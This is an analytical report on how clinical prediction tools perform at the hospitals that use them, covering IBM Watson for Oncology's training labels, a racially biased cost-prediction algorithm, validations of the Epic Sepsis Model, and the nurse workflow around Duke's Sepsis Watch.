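Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes a training session on bladder cancer. Three of the hospital's oncologists, working with five IBM engineers, marked treatments green for recommended, orange for an alternative and red for not recommended. When they reached patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such people, and the radiation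 oncologist said that it was hard to know whether to make something green without evidence. They had to choose a colour anyway, and a doctor abroad who saw it would not know that they had been unsure.

Watson was therefore trained to predict the New York doctors' preferences rather than how long patients survived. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that experience with vast numbers of patients is the next best thing to randomised trials. His argument is reasonable for a hospital with no specialists, but less convincing where local specialists have their own reasons for treating patients differently.

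Most studies of Watson measured how often it agreed with local doctors. An unpublished study at a Danish hospital found about 33% agreement, and the hospital decided not to buy Watson. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, cites 93% agreement on breast cancer at a hospital in India. Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* gives 90% for the same Indian hospital, and 73% in a separate retrospective analysis. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that agreement on past cases in a Thai study ranged from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer.

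Part of this variation comes from how researchers counted agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled studies from China, India and South Korea. In the seven studies with full data, covering 1,738 patients, Watson recommended the local team's treatment in 55% of cases. Including treatments that Watson listed for consideration raised agreement to 84%.

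In *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019) compared doctors' treatment choices with Watson's recommendations for 65 Korean patients with advanced stomach cancer and recorded the reasons for any mismatch. The doctors chose a treatment Watson recommended for 27 patients. Of the 38 mismatches, 30 concerned which standard drug regimen to use, and Korean doctors routinely gave a drug combination that American doctors did not. Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial, three could not afford a drug that national insurance did not cover, and only two mismatches were due to a complicated medical history. In China, one research team estimated that adding two locally used treatments to Watson's options would raise agreement on lung cancer from 65.8% to 93.2%.

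Most of the knowledge Watson lacked in Korea was written down in national guidelines and insurance lists, so it was not tacit. A case described by Zhou and colleagues is an exception. A Chinese patient with colon cancer had a kidney test result below the limit for a chemotherapy combination, so Watson did not recommend it. The doctors suspected a passing abnormality, repeated the test a week later and gave the treatment. Sensing when to distrust a laboratory result is closer to the tacit knowledge Polanyi described.

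Agreement also does not show who is right. The Hospitalist reports on a study in which ten Chinese oncologists agreed with Watson about half the time on high-risk breast cancer, and the investigators warned that a mismatch does not make either treatment correct. Doctors at a hospital in the Mongolian capital that had no cancer specialists followed Watson nearly 100% of the time. Their patients may have received much better treatment than they would have otherwise, but such a high rate is to be expected when nobody has the training to object.

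STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) draws on slides that Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, presented in June and July 2017. According to the slides, one or two doctors for each type of cancer had trained the system on "synthetic" patients they had invented. The number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. IBM executives had told customers that the advice was based on data from real patients. In one example, a man with lung cancer was already bleeding severely, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

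The documents contain no mention of harm to patients, and Sloan Kettering said it believed that the bleeding man was a test case. It also defended the use of invented patients, saying that old records reflect outdated treatment. Outdated treatment is a real problem with historical labels, but it does not explain why so few doctors supplied the new ones.

Watson looks more like a case of wrong incentives when judged by the test for lost knowledge, because doctors had told IBM what was wrong and the division's management received their criticism in the slides. Norden warned that a rigorous study, while IBM was already selling the product, "could be embarrassing at best".

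### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems offer extra nursing and coordination to patients with complex needs, and some use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial model that predicted the cost of each patient's care. Its developers used cost as a proxy for need, which seems sensible because sick people generally cost more to treat.

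The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Of the patients the model selected automatically, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would be 46.5% if equally sick patients had an equal chance of selection.

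They then trained new models on the same records and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They and the software's developer also tried a label that combined cost and health, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score. The number of conditions is an imperfect label too, since a condition counts only after a doctor has diagnosed it.

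The researchers found this error by comparing scores with diagnoses in existing records and splitting the results by race. They did not need to watch anyone work. Staff may well have known that some very ill patients rarely came in, but the developer could have made the same comparison without asking them.

Two reasonable labels can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. A clinic has ten candidates for three places in a support programme. The model could be trained to predict either the cost of each patient's care over the following year or the number of days on which the patient is too ill for normal activities.

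| Patient | Cost | Rank by cost | Days ill | Rank by days ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $58,000 | 1 | 35 | 7 |
| B | $41,000 | 2 | 120 | 2 |
| C | $33,000 | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| D | $24,000 | 4 | 95 | 4 |
| E | $19,000 | 5 | 140 | 1 |
| F | $14,000 | 6 | 60 | 5 |
| G | $11,000 | 7 | 110 | 3 |
| H | $8,000 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| I | $5,000 | 9 | 50 | 6 |
| J | $2,000 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Ranking by cost gives the places to A, B and C, while ranking by days ill gives them to E, B and G. A model that predicted cost perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 for finding the three most expensive patients, but 0.62 for finding the three who were ill longest. Pairing each of those three with each of the other seven gives 21 pairs, and ranking by cost puts the patient who was ill longer first in only 13 of them.

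A's cost comes from a planned hip replacement, and C takes an expensive drug that works. E cannot leave work for appointments, and G lives two hours away. Comparing the columns would show the clinic that the two labels give different results, but the clinic might need a nurse to explain why. The choice of label also depends on the programme's purpose. Cost is a defensible label for controlling spending, but if the aim is to help the people who would gain most from extra nursing, neither label measures that gain directly.

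### Five kinds of label

Developers can rarely get the label they most want. Lebovitz and colleagues point out in their 2023 article that a biopsy gives an outside check on a breast cancer diagnosis, but that most patients never have one. Each of the main options has some advantage.

| Label | Case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative outcome, such as a cost, a billing code for sepsis or a child's placement in foster care | Already in the records for almost everyone | Reflects access, payment and office policy as well as the person's condition |
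| One expert's judgement | Cheap, consistent, and possible for cases with no later outcome | Copies that expert's habits and mistakes |
| Panel of experts | Reduces individual slips and reveals disagreement | Costly, and members who share training may share errors |
| Later confirmed outcome, such as a biopsy or a year's follow-up | Can show that the experts were wrong | Slow, and often missing for people whom nobody investigated |
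| Several labels at once | Shows which cases depend on the choice of label | Needs more data, and somebody must decide what to do when the labels conflict |

A later outcome is usually the best target when it is recorded for nearly everyone. If it is recorded only for patients whom doctors already suspected of being ill, the model learns little about the ones they overlooked. Treatment can also change the outcome. If doctors recognise a dangerous infection and cure it, the record may show a patient who did well, and a model could learn that such patients are safe.

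When developers must rely on experts for labels, they should give the experts the information they would have at work, including earlier images and the option of asking for another test. If the model still receives only one image, its score will show how much that image can contribute to a properly made diagnosis, and the experts' requests for other tests will show in which cases the image is not enough.

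### Disagreement and the need for a fixed label

Merging several opinions into a single label can produce an answer that few of the experts gave. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski examined statements that people had labelled by emotion. One was labelled "approval" although most of its annotators had not chosen that label. Kucharski also compared each annotator with the consensus of the others and generally found poor agreement. Disputed cases can be dropped, as they were in the Indian evaluation of Google's retinal system, but the accuracy figures are then little guide to how a system performs on images that specialists disagree about.

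*Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (2026) traces the term "ground truth" to remote sensing in the 1960s, where one definition is information obtained by direct measurement at ground level rather than by interpreting a distant image. A radiologist's opinion of a scan would not meet that definition. A biopsy comes closer, although a pathologist still has to interpret it. Even if people construct every label, some labels are much easier to check than others.

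A fixed target is unavoidable, since a model has to be trained towards something and a doctor must eventually decide whether to operate. This is true even of methods that preserve disagreement. If three of five radiologists call a shadow malignant, a developer can train the model to output 0.6 instead of 1, but 0.6 is also a fixed target. It doesn't mean that the chance of cancer is 60%, because all five radiologists may be wrong in the same way.

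The objection does not justify keeping only one label or never revisiting it. A hospital can store each expert's answer alongside the consensus and record the reason for any request for another test. It can hold back a second label, such as one-year outcomes for a sample of patients, and check whether the model's ranking agrees with it. It can have a few experts label the same cases again some months later without seeing their first answers. If they often contradict themselves, a small gain in the model's agreement with them is not worth paying for. Before buying, the hospital can ask staff to go through the cases where two labels disagree most, because a nurse's knowledge of a patient like E or G is most likely to change the choice of label there.

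## Testing a model at the hospital that will use it: sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that it damages the patient's own organs. It affects 1.7 million American adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Staff can easily miss it because common signs such as fever, a fast heartbeat and a low white blood cell count also occur in other illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, and doctors are often sure only afterwards.

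More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Epic built the model from data on about 405,000 hospital stays and emergency visits at three health systems. Every 15 minutes, the model uses vital signs, laboratory values and other entries in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. By 2021, Epic had 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

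The model spread quickly, partly because it came with software that hospitals already had. Epic also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to a STAT investigation described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* says that nobody has to file a central report when faulty AI deprives a patient of proper care. A hospital considering the model therefore had no easy way to learn how it had worked elsewhere.

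### The first independent test

Researchers at the University of Michigan published the first independent test in 2021, three years after the release. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital, 2,552 (7%) of which involved sepsis, and counted only the scores from before the sepsis began. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, which the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Its PPV was 12%.

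Epic disputed the findings. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes the company's statement that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold. Epic said that such a threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer false ones. But it would also have missed even more cases than the two-thirds that the model already missed. The threshold used was within the range that Epic recommended, and changing it would not have raised the AUROC.

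Both the researchers and Epic cited the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. These patients were 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, not 7% of those whom clinicians had missed, as the researchers wrote and several news reports repeated. Epic argued that the model would probably have caught them in real use. If so, the benefit would be substantial, but the model flagged 6,971 patients altogether, so staff would have had to check 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

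Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model was built to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study, told MedCity News (2021) that this might explain some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures. His colleague Karandeep Singh, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, pointed out that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss cases.

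The Michigan label also used diagnosis codes, combined with national surveillance criteria, but a code counted only if the record also showed inflammation and a failing organ. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. But the hospital wants to find patients before anyone has begun treating them, and Epic's definition is clearly worse for that purpose.

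Results from other hospitals suggest that Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 sets of results for this first version and found an AUROC of 0.65. Two of the sets cover overlapping periods at Michigan, so they are not fully independent. The other nine come from hospitals in a single network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

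The alert rate varied too. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues also used a threshold of 6 in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (2024), but the system raised an alert in only 4.9% of encounters, compared with 18% of hospitalisations at Michigan.

### Clinicians' suspicions as an input

A doctor who suspects sepsis usually acts before the diagnosis is certain. She may order a blood culture, which shows whether bacteria are growing in the blood, or a lactate test, because lactate tends to rise when organs are short of oxygen. She may also start antibiotics. These orders go into the record, and the first Epic model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Suppose a nurse notices that a patient is unusually muddled and calls the doctor, who prescribes antibiotics. The model's score may then rise and trigger an alert to the nurse about a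 patient she was already worried about. Even if she never wrote down what worried her, her concern will have reached the model through the doctor's order.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they calculated the model's accuracy at three cut-off points, based on the highest score each patient had reached by then. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

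| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC was 0.53 when calculated using only scores from before the blood culture order, regardless of whether other orders had come earlier. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) compares accuracy at this level to a coin toss. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one order came before the patient met the criteria, so the usual way of testing such a model credits it for many patients whom clinicians were already investigating.

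Some of the fall occurs because records contain less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Scarce data therefore probably explains much of the Epic model's fall, but the larger size of that fall suggests that the model also relied on what clinicians had done.

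The study does not show that the clinicians were accurate. Kamran and colleagues counted early orders only among patients who turned out to have sepsis. Doctors who ordered cultures for nearly everybody would also have been early in most of these cases, but they would have ordered many needless tests. A fair comparison of the clinicians and the model would have to count false alarms for both.

An alert that repeats a clinician's suspicion can still be useful if it speeds up treatment. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, says in Healthcare IT News that clinicians looking after several patients may miss a developing pattern (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*). ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients whose physicians received the alerts got antibiotics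 sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

A software vendor's sepsis model for children also gave mixed results. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that it was less accurate in two emergency departments than the vendor had reported. After the launch, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner, but a small fall in deaths could have been due to chance. The alert went to nurses and prompted a team meeting about the child, so the study can't separate the effect of the score from that of the meeting.

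The evidence that the adult model reduces deaths is weaker than it looks. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis mortality fell by 22% at one health system that used the model. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study that found 44% lower odds of death, but that study used billing codes to identify sepsis. If an alert leads staff to notice and record milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases falls even if no more patients survive.

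### A second version, tuned to each hospital

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The new model combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it to its own past records. Epic also replaced billing codes with a clinical definition, Sepsis-3. Under this definition, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens by a set amount around the time clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics.

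In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned it. They set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
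| Share with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The new version beat the old one at every site, where the old one's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, which is the test the original had failed. For the patients it flagged correctly, the warnings came early enough for a doctor to act. Its AUROCs are still generally lower than those published for some other systems, such as Sepsis Watch and TREWS.

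The alert thresholds differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. With MetroHealth's threshold of 35, the model would have detected fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and MetroHealth's staff would have received many more alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14.

For every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, 41 involved sepsis and 959 did not. The numbers of alerts follow from the sensitivity and specificity:

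True alerts = 41 × 0.60 ≈ 25

False alerts = 959 × (1 − 0.83) ≈ 163

Staff would therefore check 188 patients to find 25 with sepsis, and the model would miss another 16. Michigan had about 270 encounters a day during the study, so the model would flag about 25 patients across the hospital in each 12-hour shift, and about three of them would have sepsis. If each check took ten minutes, the checks would take roughly four hours of staff time per shift, not counting repeated alerts for the same patient.

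These figures leave out some of the sickest patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases. If those cases are counted as having no usable warning, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis instead of 60%. Many of these patients were probably visibly ill on arrival, so a warning might have added little, but a hospital manager who reads only the 60% will expect the model to catch more cases than it does.

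Two features of the study could make the model look better than it is. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom no clinician suspected of having an infection cannot count as a missed case. The label still depends on what clinicians noticed, though no longer on billing clerks. The alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of the orders that made a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis hadn't changed after the switch to the new version, which is some reassurance. But all four sites had already used the old model's alerts, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a hospital introduces alerts for the first time.

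### Other definitions and other ways of counting

Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from clinicians to avoid the effect of live alerts. They tuned the new version on about 250,000 encounters in the Mass General Brigham health system, then tested it on another 198,494 against three definitions of sepsis. The PPVs below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
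|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients meet the SEP-1 definition. A hospital that judged the model by AUROC would choose a different definition from one that judged it by wasted checks.

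The AUROCs were also high partly because many cases were easy. About two-thirds of these encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and most patients with a minor problem, such as a sprained wrist, are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. The best-balanced threshold for this group was 18, compared with 9 for all patients, and more than a third of the group still scored at least that high.

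Using only scores from before clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference under any of the definitions, which supports the finding of Wong and colleagues. Using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. But a measure that reflects the precision of the alerts improved, so this cut-off may have changed which patients the researchers were comparing. The new version has largely overcome the timing problem, but the lactate result is a reason to check it at each site.

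Studies also differ in what they count. Most take one score per patient, usually the highest, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and nurses have to deal with the alerts as they come. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a version of the model without local tuning both per patient and per prediction, using 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system, again with the alerts hidden. The per-patient evaluation gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. The per-prediction evaluation tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. It gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one.

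Counting patients makes the model look better than it should. For a patient with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any false alarms from earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. The hourly method may be too strict, since it treats a warning nine hours ahead as a mistake. It also compares patients at the same point in their stay, so the model gets no credit for the fact that most sepsis appears soon after arrival. This may be one reason why Wong and colleagues, who also scored individual predictions, got higher AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.86, for sepsis within four hours. Both methods are reasonable, but the hourly one is closer to what a nurse experiences.

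Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, and the muting that followed also silenced later, correct alerts. Wong and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded to the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues, noting that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that the current sepsis model had since done well in four health systems. That is correct, and the pooled AUROC of 0.65 should not be used to judge the new version. But according to figures Epic gave to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in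 August 2025, compared with 95 using its replacement.

### What local knowledge could have changed

Better modelling fixed much of the first version's weakness. Epic changed the label, the type of model and the tuning all at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. At Tufts, however, a version without local tuning reached a per-patient AUROC of 0.86, well within the range of the four tuned sites. The hospitals differ, but this suggests that the new label and model produced much of the improvement without local tuning.

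The best candidate for lost knowledge concerns the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Any ward nurse could have told Epic that a patient on antibiotics is usually one whom somebody already suspects of having an infection. That warning is specific, and it predicts the failure that Kamran and colleagues later measured. Epic says that administrators at customer hospitals could see the formula and all the inputs, so a hospital could easily have shown them to its nurses. But none of these studies describes a clinician who gave such a warning before the launch, or a project that ignored one, so there is too little evidence for the case to pass the test for lost knowledge. The unreliability of billing codes was already well known to researchers, so it was not tacit knowledge.

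Incentives help explain why so many hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside Epic had published a test of it, but they don't explain its low accuracy. Infrastructure matters in a narrower way, since the new version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process the blood.

Sites still differ after tuning, and many alerts are false. Some of the differences come from the mix of patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the new version is better at spotting infections that patients arrive with than those that begin in hospital, and an analyst can check this from the records alone. Staff are more likely to know things that the records show poorly. A night nurse may know that the laboratory is slow after midnight, and a cancer nurse may know that a particular patient's alarming readings are normal for that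 patient. Such knowledge could help separate the 25 true alerts from the 163 false ones. Wong and colleagues recommend that bedside nurses screen the alerts, but their study doesn't measure how well nurses would do it.

Some newer sepsis models use large language models to read doctors' and nurses' notes, which may mention confusion or a suspected infection. Dutta and colleagues say the Epic model might also perform better if future versions used such text. Notes would give the model more of what practitioners know, but they would also bring back the original problem, because a note that mentions a possible infection shows that its writer has already thought of it. Researchers would then have to measure accuracy before the first such note as well as before the first order.

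### How to test the model on site

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run Epic's models silently before using them. The steps below build on that advice and on the methods of the studies above.

The hospital first tunes the model, if the software allows it, and runs it silently on new patients. Nobody on the wards sees the scores, so they can't influence the orders that later define a case. The run has to be long enough to contain a useful number of patients with sepsis. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs:

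Cases = 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 370

If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, the test needs about 12,300 encounters, or four months at a hospital with 100 a day. Separate estimates for the emergency department and the wards take longer. Patients without a usable score should stay in the count. Doctors should also review a random sample of records, including those of patients who never had a culture, because an automated label such as Sepsis-3 cannot identify cases that everyone overlooked.

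Next, the hospital compares the time of each alert with the time when clinicians first acted. The first order for a culture, lactate or antibiotics is easy to find in the record, but a nurse may have been worried for an hour before the doctor ordered anything. For a few weeks, nurses on some wards could record when they first suspect sepsis in a patient, including suspicions that turn out to be wrong. The hospital can then calculate the nurses' sensitivity and PPV and compare them with the model's. The most useful result is the number of patients with sepsis whom the model flagged before anyone suspected it. Dividing the total number of flagged patients by this number gives the number of patients staff must check for each potentially useful alert, which is a stricter measure than PPV.

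The hospital can then set the threshold, or a separate one for each setting if patients differ between settings as much as they did at Mass General Brigham. The right threshold depends on who will respond, because a dedicated team can check more patients than a nurse with other work to do. Before anyone chooses, the people who will check patients should see what each option means in practice, for example "25 patients a shift, three with sepsis, two missed".

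The analysts then replay the silent run at the chosen threshold and count the alerts in each shift on each ward. They should include repeated alerts and apply the muting rule that the hospital intends to use, since muting can hide important warnings. They should judge whether the plan is realistic by the count for the busiest shift, not by a daily average. Wong and colleagues found that alerts were most frequent just after admission, so the emergency department may get far more than its share.

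Before it sees any of these results, the hospital should decide what would stop the launch. A target copied from the literature may not help much. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% is a reasonable compromise, but at Mass General Brigham the new version's PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold. A limit based on the hospital's own staffing is easier to defend. For example, managers could agree not to launch if the busiest shift brings more alerts than staff have time to check, or if raising the threshold to a manageable level leaves almost no patients whom the model finds before the clinicians do. They should write down the limits and name the person who will apply them.

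That person also needs the authority to turn the alerts off later. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the first version jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. A threshold that produced a manageable number of alerts one month could overwhelm staff the next, so the hospital has to keep counting alerts after the launch.

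## Staffing the work between an alert and its response

Once a hospital has chosen a threshold, someone has to review each patient the system flags, and a doctor has to decide whether to treat. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched its own sepsis system, Sepsis Watch, in November 2018 and assigned the reviews to a small team of nurses who worked mostly outside the emergency department.

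The hospital had already tried sending alerts straight to frontline staff. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) reports that for some high-risk patients a pop-up appeared in the record more than 100 times a day, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who did fieldwork at Duke before the launch, puts the figure at 63% in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018).

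### From the tablet to the doctor's order

Every hour, the Sepsis Watch model estimates each adult emergency patient's risk of meeting the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A separate program checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets the criteria. A nurse from the rapid response team, which looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, sees the results on a tablet. A black card means the patient meets the criteria, and a red card means an estimated risk above 60%. At that threshold, the positive predictive value was 20%, so about four in five red cards were false alarms.

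Suppose a man who came in with a cough gets a red card. The nurse opens his record, reads the notes and test results, and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for him. If the doctor sees no need for sepsis treatment, the nurse moves the man to a list of screened patients, or the two agree to keep watching him. If the doctor agrees he needs treatment, the emergency staff order and give it. The nurse then follows a checklist of steps due within three and six hours, and phones again if one is missing. She cannot diagnose sepsis or start treatment herself.

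The emergency department's medical director warned the doctors to expect calls from noon on the first day. Besides the app, the tablet held a map of the department and phone numbers for all its clinicians. The nurses needed both, because they had rarely dealt with these doctors before.

### What the nurses had to work out

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) call what the nurses did to fit Sepsis Watch into the hospital "repair work". Royer (2020), summarizing their study, explains that the system upset the usual order of authority because nurses were now phoning senior doctors about a possible diagnosis in patients the nurses had never seen.

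The nurses had to learn when to call doctors. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians, starting four months into the implementation. The nurses avoided calling just before a shift change and discussed patients from the same part of the department in one call. If a doctor was resuscitating someone, a nurse might wait an hour or two to get through. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that the nurses asked doctors how they were, partly to judge their mood.

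The nurses also had to learn what to say when they called doctors. One nurse described opening with a greeting and the patient's name, bed and main complaint. She then mentioned the tests and drugs the doctor had already ordered, and asked whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. Mentioning the orders showed that she had read the record, and asking a question left the decision with the doctor. The designers had not planned for nurses to read the record before calling, but the nurses added this step to prepare for doctors' questions, and Sandhu's account of the workflow includes it.

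Some doctors were suspicious at first. They asked who was calling and whether the call had to do with lawsuits, because they feared being sued if they declined to treat a patient who later developed sepsis. The nurses generally did not argue. One told Sandhu that the doctors knew the patients, while she was looking at a computer screen. Another said that doctors would not take it well if a stranger urged them to start antibiotics. This tact probably kept the doctors answering the phone, but it also made nurses unlikely to press the point when they thought a doctor was wrong.

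The hardest question to answer was why a score was high. The model doesn't explain its scores, and its developers had not made explanations a priority because the treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever the cause. Doctors still asked, especially about patients who looked well. In WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* (2020), Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". Nurses could describe what they had found in the record, which might be a good reason to treat the patient, but the model could have based the score on something else.

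Observing the old routine would not have revealed the best time to call or the best opening, because nobody was making such calls yet. But one difficulty was foreseeable. Before the launch, Elish, a researcher working with the project team, recorded a concern that nurses would have to interpret the tool in ways nobody had trained them for. The team did train the nurses at length, but the model gave no reasons for its output, and training could not supply them.

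### Two years of design with frontline staff

Frontline clinicians proposed the project in 2015. They told the team that most failures in sepsis care came from missed follow-up rather than missed diagnosis. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) reports figures from March to August 2018, before the launch, that are consistent with this. Within three hours, 90% of the 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department had a blood culture, but only 62% had antibiotics, and 51% had both plus a lactate test. Much of the software therefore tracks treatment after the diagnosis. A team that started with a prediction model might not have built that part.

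Nurses reviewed successive versions of the app, and doctors helped set the threshold. During a three-month silent run, clinical leaders checked 50 high-risk cases. The team agreed that one nurse could handle at most four high-risk alerts an hour. The actual load was much lower. About 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis, and seven more were at high risk.

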